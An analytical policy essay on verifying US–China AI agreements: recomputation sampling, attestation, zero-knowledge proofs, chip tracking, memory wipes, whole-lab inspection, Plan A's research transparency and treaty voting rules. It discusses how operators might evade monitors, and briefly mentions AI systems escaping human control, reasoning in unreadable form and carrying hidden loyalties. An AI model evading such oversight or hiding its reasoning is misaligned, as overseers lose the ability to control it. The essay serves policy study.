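Recomputing everything would take as many chips as the original work, so the system relies on random samples. Suppose the operator has misdeclared 300 segments of computing, and the inspectorate checks 1% of all segments. Each false segment has a 99% chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

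1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

With only 30 false segments, the chance of detection would be 26%. Random visits to 20 of 200 data centres gave an 8% chance of catching a violator. Sampling computations can therefore be much more effective than sampling buildings, because a large violation leaves many false records and inspectors need to find only one.

The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 random checks without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the work was false. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, however, 0.1% is the work of 200 chips. Whether that matters depends on the limit the agreement sets.

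Recomputation also requires an honestly reported computation to give the same result when it is rerun. Computers round numbers as they go, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Cankaya argues that operators can solve this by recording the type of chip, the software, the exact model, how they divided the work and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes constantly during inference. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns on a model with about four billion weights, which is tiny compared with the leading companies' models.

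Some honest work will probably still fail the check. A mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If inspectors dismiss too many mismatches, a cheat can pass off violations as errors, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of investigations, each revealing more than the last.

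Inspectors could use those investigations to collect secrets. If they made 10,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 failed even when the developer was honest, they would have grounds for an investigation about once a day. Negotiators would need to limit what an unexplained mismatch entitles inspectors to see, much as older treaties limited the number of visits.

The sealed room can run any program. Cankaya counts this as an advantage because inspectors could re-examine old records with better software, but it also creates the main risk of collecting too much data. The hashes cover all traffic in and out, so equipment installed to look for large training runs could later check what customers ask a model about. Some of Cankaya's example rules, such as a ban on using AI for fraud, would require software to read users' conversations.

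The best safeguard is a rule that the room runs only programs both sides have signed. This partly addresses Daley's fear that future software will extract more from stored reports, because the operator keeps the readable records and can refuse to sign a new program. But a government under pressure to prove its innocence may find it hard to refuse.

### The precedent of warhead inspection

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. A radiation detector can help confirm that a container holds a warhead, but a detailed reading could also reveal the warhead's design. So they built information barriers, which take the reading inside sealed equipment, compare it with agreed criteria and show the inspector only a yes or no. Cankaya describes two American examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS used custom hardware for one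 specific comparison.

The difficulty was proving that the electronics did nothing else. The host worries that the equipment secretly stores the reading, while the inspector worries that it will give a positive result for an empty box. Cankaya writes that after three decades, researchers have built mutually trusted electronics only with extremely simple chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

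Because of that record, Cankaya gives each government its own computers instead of asking both to trust the same computer. Still, an information barrier runs one fixed test on one object, while the sealed room would have to rerun some of the most complex software in the world. The warhead research supports releasing only a verdict, but it gives little assurance that anyone can build such a room for AI soon.

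### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Another approach is attestation, in which an AI chip or device signs a statement about where it is or what it has run. The chip signs with a secret key that its owner cannot read, so the owner cannot forge the signature. For example, the chip could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware attestation as one of four ways to check developers, alongside human-led audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and protection for whistleblowers.

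Attestation could give the most direct view of a chip's work. Some of the necessary features already exist, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current and next-generation chips are secure enough for rival states. Manufacturers tend to put speed ahead of security, and they usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust statements signed by American-designed chips, and American inspectors would have to trust those signed by Huawei's.

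Zero-knowledge proofs replace some of this trust with mathematics by showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If she answers correctly 20 times in a row, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, because with identical balls she would have to guess and would succeed only about once in a million tries. He still doesn't learn which ball is which colour.

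A developer could similarly prove, without showing anyone the weights, that a declared model produced an answer. But in one test that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Proving every answer would be impractical, but proving a random sample is more manageable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

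Cankaya expects each proof to cost ten times as much for a model 100 times larger, although that extrapolates well beyond the models tested. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang also dispute that such proofs are impractical for measuring the compute used in the largest training runs.

Proofs would leave gaps even if they took little computing power. Standard systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which a company may want to keep secret. Researchers have begun to hide the architecture too, but so far for a simpler kind of model. A proof about a declared computation also cannot show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need network devices or some other way to account for the rest of the chips' time.

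### Six layers of evidence

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent approaches.

| Approach | What it would provide | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | The most direct view of the work | Security is unproven, and owners might have to replace chips |
| Network devices | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
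| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements to compare with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise, and close monitoring might take millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Simple enough to start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Simple enough to start soon | Some people lie well |
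| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted messages | Needs no cooperation from the inspected state | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

Two approaches that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have a 75% chance, but only if they failed independently. Combining devices with human sources makes it less likely that both fail together, because a government would need staff to tamper with a device, and any of them might reveal it. AI development can also involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors in its GPT-4 paper. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

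Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get round the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The approaches that rely on people could start sooner, as could the human inspectors proposed in *An international AI slowdown is ready*.

### The pilots of 2026

Some of the research needed for these devices is under way. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could check AI systems without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes two pilots. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network devices on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks.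 That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, which should make the results more credible than a manufacturer's own tests.

Amodo has also published figures for one component, a method of proving that a computer has erased its memory. Inspectors might use it to check that a group of chips isn't holding undeclared work, such as a partly trained model. They send a starting number, which the computer uses to fill its memory with other numbers. They then ask for the contents of random locations, allowing too little time for the computer to recalculate them. If it answers correctly in time, it must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

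*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports mixed results. A Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. From measurements on larger hardware, the company estimated that erasing the memory of a tray of Nvidia's much more powerful GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the tray's disks also had to be erased. In the disk test, a drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160. The company's earlier published results left out part of the security requirement, and it later corrected them.

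A data centre would lose 14% of its working time to a weekly 24-hour wipe and 0.4% to a weekly 43-minute one. Cankaya thinks a complete verification system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Regular wipes may therefore be practical only if operators keep the disks somewhere else.

These are useful engineering results, but they don't show how much information a full system would leak or how often it would catch a cheating government. Cankaya lists basic unsolved problems, including how to install the network devices securely and how to power them.

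### Starting with inference

An agreement could begin by checking only that certain data centres run inference. Inference is easier to monitor because a few hundred chips can work as a unit, and the traffic in and out includes the text of questions and answers. Monitoring training requires devices on much faster internal networks, or a monitored area that may cover an entire cluster. A reply in the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* argues that it probably makes sense to start with inference and audit finished models until checks on training are ready. Starting with inference would also give both governments experience with the devices before either had to open its training runs to monitoring.

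The case against inference checks is that inference can also be part of training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes this use from serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes of these checks would probably be ineffective, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) needs relatively little communication between servers.

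That criticism is strong against a check that relies only on slow cables, but weaker against recomputation, which can confirm which model produced a particular answer. Recomputation cannot show what someone later does with the answer, though, so inspectors would still have to find the places where training might happen.

Checking inference first therefore seems sensible as a trial of the equipment, but risky as the only way to verify compliance with an important limit. Cankaya likewise expects that measuring totals, such as the share of compute used for training, would not be enough to catch covert development.

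### Three powers a device can have

A monitoring device can be a tool of control even if it reveals nothing. Some devices only report what happened and leave governments to respond. Others make chips slow down or stop unless someone keeps renewing a licence. Still others can switch chips off on command.

The difference between a reporting device and a licence system matters most when one fails. A failed reporting device leaves a gap in the records but lets work continue, whereas a failed licence system stops work. Whoever issues the licences can also halt a rival's AI industry by doing nothing, which is easier to explain away than sending a shutdown command.

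There is a serious argument for letting devices block forbidden work as well as report it. Baker and colleagues note that chips with this ability could not be used for a violation even in a data centre that inspectors never found. A licence could also stop a forbidden training run before it finished, when a report might come too late. But the same feature would be extremely valuable to an enemy in a crisis, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it.

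They also describe a compromise in which the inspected country issues its own licences. A small, known set of its chips would approve all the others, and the inspectorate would monitor every message to and from that set. The inspectorate could not refuse licences, but it could notice a hidden data centre, which would need them too. The country would still have to protect the licensing chips from sabotage, perhaps by keeping spares in secure places.

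### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. The Chinese government also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's.

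Nvidia denied the allegation and argued that a built-in way for outsiders to disable a chip would help hackers and hostile states. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." No public evidence shows that the H20 had a back door, but Nvidia could not easily prove that it didn't, for the same reason that scientists struggled to build a trusted information barrier. American inspectors offering monitoring devices to Chinese data centres would face the same suspicion.

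The Chip Security Act was among the American proposals that worried the regulator. Its supporters want to stop smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that traders at a Shenzhen market openly sold restricted H100s. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced that May, would have given the commerce secretary 180 days to require location checks on exported chips. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed acceptable methods including audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and location signals (pings).

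In a ping check, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s. The check discloses very little, since it can show roughly where a chip is without revealing what the chip is doing. However, MIRI found that current chips were not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from faking the answer.

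In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), its representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the better objection that any location feature gives hackers something new to attack. That is more a reason to keep the feature simple and let outsiders test it than to leave it out.

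Under one clause of the bill, nobody may read it as requiring a kill switch or a feature that disables chips outside a permitted area. The clause would not stop a company from adding one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one later, so a Chinese buyer would have good reason not to treat it as a ban. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates the clause when it quotes it and says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

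The bill has become more flexible as it has moved through Congress. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gave the government a year to act and called for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits should be random or come at very short notice. In June the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that would begin with an assessment of possible methods (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

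By early December, a scandal at Nvidia had increased Congress's interest in restricting chip sales, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. The main one would block sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since it was one of three chip bills under consideration in November.

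Even if it becomes law, the Act would be a poor model for checks between rivals. It would let the United States track chips it sells abroad without giving any other country a similar right. Chinese companies would have no say in the design and no way to confirm that the chips transmitted only their location.

### Keeping a device on the reporting side

Publishing a device's design would let engineers from both countries look for hidden functions. They would also have to confirm that the finished devices matched the design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the devices and taking apart a random sample. These checks work best for simple equipment. Under the Open Skies Treaty, both sides could test a camera by photographing a target, but no comparable test can rule out every hidden function in an advanced chip.

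Joint manufacture could similarly reassure both sides, since each could watch the other's engineers. It would be difficult for AI chips, which only a few factories can make, but much easier for a separate device that only calculates hashes. Cankaya would instead have several suppliers make the devices independently and compare their outputs. That is probably more realistic for the United States and China, which would otherwise have to agree on a factory.

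A device should also have no way to receive a command that affects the AI chips. The glass splitter in Cankaya's design meets this requirement because it only copies light. But some designs also pass the traffic through a gateway that removes hidden signals, and a fault or an attack there could cut off the data centre. A treaty could let the operator bypass the gateway in an emergency, provided the bypass left a record the operator had to explain. Memory wipes need a limit too, since an inspectorate that could order them at will could keep interrupting a company's work.

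Software updates can add functions to a device that both sides have already approved. Cankaya therefore wants the devices on the cables to be built so that nobody can reprogram them. The computers in the sealed room must accept new programs, but they have no control over the AI chips. A bad program there could expose secrets but couldn't stop any work, so the two governments could negotiate over new audit questions without reopening the issue of who can turn off the data centre.

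Dividing keys among several parties also helps, depending on what the keys do. Suppose Washington and Beijing each hold one of two keys. If chips need both keys to keep running, either government can stop them by withholding its own, whereas if chips need both keys to shut down, neither can stop them alone. An agreement that includes a shutdown power should therefore require several approvals to interrupt work and none to continue it.

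These choices would not stop Washington from using chips as leverage in other ways. It can already restrict new sales to China by law, without putting anything in the hardware. A shutdown feature would extend that leverage to chips Chinese companies had already bought and installed.

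## Should inspectors be given full access to AI companies?

Monitoring devices that two hostile governments both trust may be years away. Some researchers think that, without waiting for these devices, people could check AI companies now if governments let them see almost everything. One proposal would let inspectors from each country into the other's companies, and another would open nearly all AI research to the public.

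### Inspectors inside the company

In August 2026 Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, proposed whole-lab inspection in AI Frontiers. The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and read the company's messages, work logs, code and computing records, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja mainly want to stop AI systems from designing ever better successors faster than people can supervise.

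Choussat and Khoja argue that giving inspectors full access needs no new technology. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments. An inspector would need little more than permission to read these records, and could use AI to search them. They compare hiding a forbidden training run from such inspectors to taking off in a plane without air-traffic control noticing.

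The argument for full access is strongest for bans on certain kinds of research, which are the hardest rules to verify with monitoring devices. An inspector who reads the code and the team's messages could often tell what a project was for.

Choussat and Khoja also think inspections would harm companies less than it seems, because their trade secrets already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's message system, and a foreign government can bribe them or hack the network. They are right to consider existing leaks, since what matters is how much inspectors would add to what a rival's spies already know, but nobody has measured that. An inspector could read a whole method on the day the company finished it, along with every failed attempt, while a spy may get only fragments, months late, without knowing whether they work.

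Their remaining premise is that chips are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of today's roughly 20 million chips would be about 300,000, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in about three months at the speed assumed earlier. Tracing chips would keep a hidden project much smaller than the leading companies, but such a project could still be harmful.

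Choussat and Khoja cite the precedent of American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But the hosts could cover the warheads, so the precedent supports narrow access better than full access.

### From reading to deciding

Choussat and Khoja list restrictions that inspectors could enforce once they had access. Inspectors could limit how long AI agents work on their own, stop AI systems from starting training runs, and block the release of a model whose abilities had grown too much. They could also limit training to a list of permitted subjects, such as medicine. Although the access is read-only, enforcing these restrictions would give inspectors influence over what the company does next.

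Governments could write the limits into the agreement so that inspectors only have to apply them. This works for numerical limits, such as a maximum of eight hours for an unsupervised agent. It works less well when inspectors have to judge whether training on a set of medical problems would also improve a model's general reasoning. An inspector whose country has its own AI companies might rule against a rival's best project, and it would be hard to tell whether the ruling was honest.

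Refusing access would also be dangerous. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if a country shut inspectors out, its rival could restrict exports, sabotage key suppliers or attack training runs through computer networks. When AI Frontiers' article appeared on an online forum, a commenter objected that governments would classify their most important projects and keep inspectors away. The reply was that secrecy alone would justify sabotage. The threat of sabotage would deter cheats, but governments with legitimate secrets would face it too. Brazil was able to cover its centrifuges and negotiate for months, but doing the same would be much riskier under this arrangement.

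Employees would lose a lot of privacy too. Messages on a company's system can reveal who is ill, in debt or unhappy with a manager, and a foreign government could use this information to recruit or threaten people. Choussat and Khoja warn that spies might bribe or coerce staff, especially Chinese nationals at American companies. Their proposal would let Chinese inspectors read those employees' messages, and it includes no limit on what the inspectors may do with them.

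### Opening research to everyone

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes further. It recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The project's preferred version of the deal includes "total research transparency", which would let anyone in the world see nearly all AI research as soon as it happened, while model weights stayed secret.

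The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. Anyone could send a request, but only the models' answers could come out. Research data centres would hold the chips for training and experiments. Several companies would run their own facilities on a shared campus. American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logged its work, with help from monitoring devices. Outsiders could buy time on the chips and run experiments on partly trained models, just as company researchers do.

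The logs from the research data centres would feed three databases:

- an opaque internal database, which holds the weights, some training data and some training settings, and which no human can read directly
- a transparent internal database, which holds everything else, including code and the models' written reasoning, and which researchers on the campus can read
- a transparent public database, which records what researchers do on the campus and all the information that goes in or out.

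A member of the public could, for example, ask an AI to search the transparent internal database and write a report. To protect the weights, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte a second, and users bid for shares of that bandwidth. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. That seems to assume an enormous model or a thief with very little of the bandwidth. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take less than 12 days to send using all the bandwidth, or about three years using 1% of it. The cap would therefore slow a theft, but someone would still have to notice it.

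The AI Futures Project compared this plan with two more secretive ones, and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Option | Who could see the research | Guess at the share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and both countries' auditors; outsiders get reports that both sides have approved | 47% |
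| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | 14% |

The project calls these guesses very rough and says its members are not security experts. The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of better training data, much of which would stay in the opaque database. The second is high because researchers can remember a good method when they go home. Reaching 14% would require confining people to the site, including the inspectors, who could then tell their own governments very little. A fourth option, banning large-scale research, would leave few new methods to leak.

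In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the plan's second principle, after buying time, is total transparency. But one of his co-authors has written that the plan could work with less openness.

### Why openness might limit abuse

The project's main argument about abuse is that secrets shared with a few officials give those officials power. A corrupt regulator could punish a company it disliked and cite evidence that nobody else may see. A company could also claim persecution when the regulator had treated it fairly. If the records are public, judges and outside scientists can tell whether the regulator acted fairly.

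Publication would also remove the advantage an inspector gets from private access, because a Chinese official couldn't take home any secrets that Chinese companies didn't already have. It would make cheating harder too, since a company might learn how a small, overworked team of auditors operates but couldn't predict what thousands of strangers would look for. If a company trained a hidden political loyalty into its models, outsiders could trace it, whereas a government that shared the company's politics might ignore it.

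The project also expects companies to race less if they cannot keep what they discover. For example, each might otherwise try to develop AI that reasons in a form people can't read, for fear that a competitor would do it first.

Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* gives the best first-hand evidence that limited access can fail. Its author works at METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, and helped to produce a report on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance that each question was relevant to the risk of AI systems escaping human control, and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also redact their answers, so for months only a few METR employees could discuss all the evidence. When others finally saw it, they raised points the team had missed.

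This is a good reason to give inspectors wider access, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone. METR depended on the companies' cooperation. An inspectorate with a legal right to ask open-ended questions, and enough experts to discuss the answers, could avoid much of the trouble without publishing anything. The author expects the world to end up closer to that arrangement, since total transparency would expose very valuable company secrets and erase much of America's lead over China.

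Publicity restrains officials only where people can act on what they read. As Algorism, an ethics project, puts it, "Evidence does not enforce itself." An American company could use public records to challenge officials in court. In China the courts and the press would probably be much less useful against the state. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises the plan for overlooking how AI could concentrate power in the ruling party. The AI Futures Project admits that publication could also discourage some safety research, because a company that tested its models for bad behaviour could not keep embarrassing results private.

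### The critics

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes several critics who reject the whole idea of slowing AI down. The writer Ramez Naam thinks Plan A violates at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches, and calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". Maxwell Tabarrok objects to sacrificing property rights and giving new institutions so much power before anyone clearly understands the risks and solutions.

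Zvi replies that people who don't expect superintelligence soon are right to oppose the plan, but those who do expect it need to offer a better one. That is fair, but it doesn't show that this much access is needed even if superintelligence is close. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which side is right about the technology. He suggests that the two sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both more willing to accept a slowdown.

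Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the plan's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most people hardly notice. The comparison works well for counting chips but not for whole-lab inspection, since a drug inspector doesn't normally read all the messages of a company's scientists, let alone on behalf of a rival government.

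Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that the checks in Plan A would catch companies and countries that broke the deal but would do little to stop governments from abusing it. He also thinks that forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to invent better methods. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agrees that disclosure would weaken this incentive but calls that an advantage, because it wants fewer new methods. It responds to the concern about government abuse by arguing that the American president can already commandeer companies and block exports, and that the plan would let everyone else see what the US government can see. A commenter replied that a president would lose political support by using those powers and that a court might object. A president has to invoke them openly, whereas monitoring equipment would already be running.

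The monitoring would also reach customers. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would allow a million times more computing power for AI services that may keep users' conversations than for services that guarantee not to. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan could work with much more private use, but conceded that governments might adopt it and later drop the privacy rules. Astral Codex Ten, though sympathetic, raises a similar concern that a government could ban companies from releasing model weights, as the plan proposes, but never make the research public.

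The same critique points out that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. The project's author replied that handling such cases one by one would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but if bans are decided this way, each government could make more demands as it sees more of its rival's research.

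The most serious objection to total transparency may be that nobody can undo it, as a commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement pointed out. Another commenter noted that new methods could make models whose weights are already public much more dangerous. The AI Futures Project agrees that published methods would help covert projects, but expects a chip shortage to hold them back. An excerpt in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives a roughly 10% chance that such a project would secretly match top human experts before 2040, although *Additional research for Plan A* says team members had different intuitions about this.

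The same excerpt gives a 50% chance that the deal will collapse or become much weaker by then. If it does, the limits on training may disappear, but everyone will still have the published methods.

### Two governments, an inspectorate or the public

The table applies the four-part test of control to three possible recipients of full access.

| Question | Two rival governments | A neutral inspectorate | The public |
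|---|---|---|---|
| Does it collect too much? | Yes, and each has companies that could use it | Yes, but it has no AI companies to help | Yes, though nobody gets it exclusively |
| Can anyone use it as pressure? | Yes, through accusations and threats over refusals | Yes, by delaying a clean report | Officials less easily, competitors more easily |
| Does checking become approving? | Probably, if inspectors judge each project | Probably, for the same reason | Not by itself, because governments still decide |
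| Does it bind some more than others? | It costs the leader most and may miss classified work | The same, and nobody inspects the inspectorate | It costs companies with better methods more than those with more chips |

Giving a rival government full access looks like the worst option, but it might be worth accepting for a few years if governments urgently needed to enforce a ban on some kind of research and had no other way to check compliance. A neutral inspectorate seems better for most rules, but only if, unlike UNSCOM in Iraq, it controls the information it collects.

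The argument for public access rests largely on distrust of officials, and publishing only what the officials do would address much of that concern. An inspectorate could publish which records it asked for, who read them and the reasons for its rulings, leaving out the technical details. Outsiders would spot fewer unexpected dangers than if they could read everything, but they could still catch an inspector who favoured one company, and a hidden AI project would learn far fewer of the companies' methods. Governments could still publish the research itself later.

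## Who could order an AI inspection, and who could block it?

A government that can order inspections alone can use them to harass a rival, but if many governments must agree first, a violator with enough allies can block them. In proposed AI agreements, the trigger for an inspection ranges from a vote by two governments to an alarm that no government controls.

### Who needs the votes

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The 1996 agreement reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* instead requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its own council to approve a request within 96 hours. The 30-vote threshold was a compromise between the United States, which had wanted requests to go ahead unless the council stopped them, and China, which had wanted a two-thirds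 majority. The treaty has not taken effect, so nobody has used the rule.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose an AI agreement has a 41-member council. The accuser and the accused both sit on it but may not vote, which leaves 39 voters. On one request, 22 members vote for an inspection, eight vote against and nine abstain.

| Rule | Votes that decide | Help the accused needs to block it | Result |
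|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless three-quarters object | 31 to stop it | 31 members who vote against | Inspection |
| Needs a majority of all members | 21 to approve it | 19 who vote against or abstain | Inspection |
| Needs the test-ban treaty's share of members | 25 to approve it | 15 who vote against or abstain | No inspection |
| Needs consensus | No objections | One who objects | No inspection |
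| Starts automatically | None | None | Inspection if a reading crosses the agreed line |

If the accused country put pressure on its trading partners, it could block the inspection under the majority rule by persuading just two of the 22 supporters to abstain. Under the chemical rule, it would need 23 more members to vote against the inspection. Many countries would have no stake in a dispute between the United States and China and good reason to stay out of it, so most cases could depend on whether an abstention helps the accuser or the accused.

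The test-ban treaty also splits the decision into stages. After the first few weeks, an inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it, but inspectors need a separate majority vote before they can drill. An AI agreement could likewise make it easy to start a visit that only counts chips and harder to get permission to read code. That would protect secrets better than a single vote on everything, though a developer could delete records while the council debated access to the code.

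### Two draft treaties

The most detailed texts come from people who want to stop the development of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty would create an agency with a 15-member council, consisting of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Two months after the book appeared, MIRI published its own version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which shares much of the wording but gives the council's powers to the United States and China.

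| Clause | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the 15 council members | The United States and China must both agree |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the agency's call | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
| Inspections in one party's territory | 20 a year, and a council majority can change the number | 20 a year, and both governments must agree to change the number |
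| Choosing the team | Accuser and accused both approve it | The same |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The agency reviews them, and its silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Details of declared training runs | Stay inside the agency unless it finds a violation | Go to the United States and China |
| Amending the treaty | Any party can block it | The two governments decide |

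The book's draft limits the power to inspect by requiring credible information, capping visits to each country at 20 a year and having inspectors chosen jointly. But it doesn't limit how many of those visits one rival can request, so one government could use all 20 against another if the council agreed. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe prevented this by letting no single rival use more than half the quota. Choosing inspectors jointly could also cause delay, because the accused government can reject any number of people. The agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors whom governments have already approved, which would reduce the delay.

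Other clauses let the inspection power grow. Eight council members can raise the cap from 20 inspections to 200. A majority can also lower the limits on training and widen the list of restricted research, so that more activity counts as dangerous and can be grounds for an inspection. The agency's director-general can make such changes immediately if waiting would risk security. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them, but the draft doesn't say whether the director-general can then issue them again.

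The agency could also go from checking work to approving it. It can extend its 30-day review of a training run as many times as it likes, although the government concerned may appeal against excessive delay. If the agency has concerns about a run, it can pause the run until it considers it safe.

The draft sets no limit on how long an inspection lasts and gives the host no right to cover anything, relying on inspectors to take "absolute care" with secrets. Before the inspectors enter, officials may search anyone leaving the site, whereas the chemical convention exempts people and private cars. The 24 hours begin only after the council has approved the inspection, and the council has no deadline for its vote, so a cheat with allies on the council might have weeks to remove evidence. According to the annotations, the drafters are not experts in international law and the numbers are guesses,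 so negotiators could fix much of this.

The United States and China seem less likely to accept the vote, because none of the five permanent members has a veto. With British and French support, the United States could send inspectors to China if five of the ten elected members agreed. China and Russia together would need six to send inspectors to the United States. The United States and China both joined the chemical convention, under which neither can block an inspection alone, but they probably have more to lose from an inspection of their best AI laboratory than of a chemical plant.

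### Two governments with a veto

Scher and colleagues avoid that problem by letting either government block anything. They argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt faster. More countries could join the council later, although MIRI's 2026 summary says the council would consist of the two governments "initially and perhaps ultimately".

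As a result, no challenge inspection could take place in the United States or China without that country's consent. This matters most for hidden data centres, which challenge inspections exist to find, because declared ones would be monitored continuously anyway. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other government could keep using its spies and satellites, but it couldn't send inspectors.

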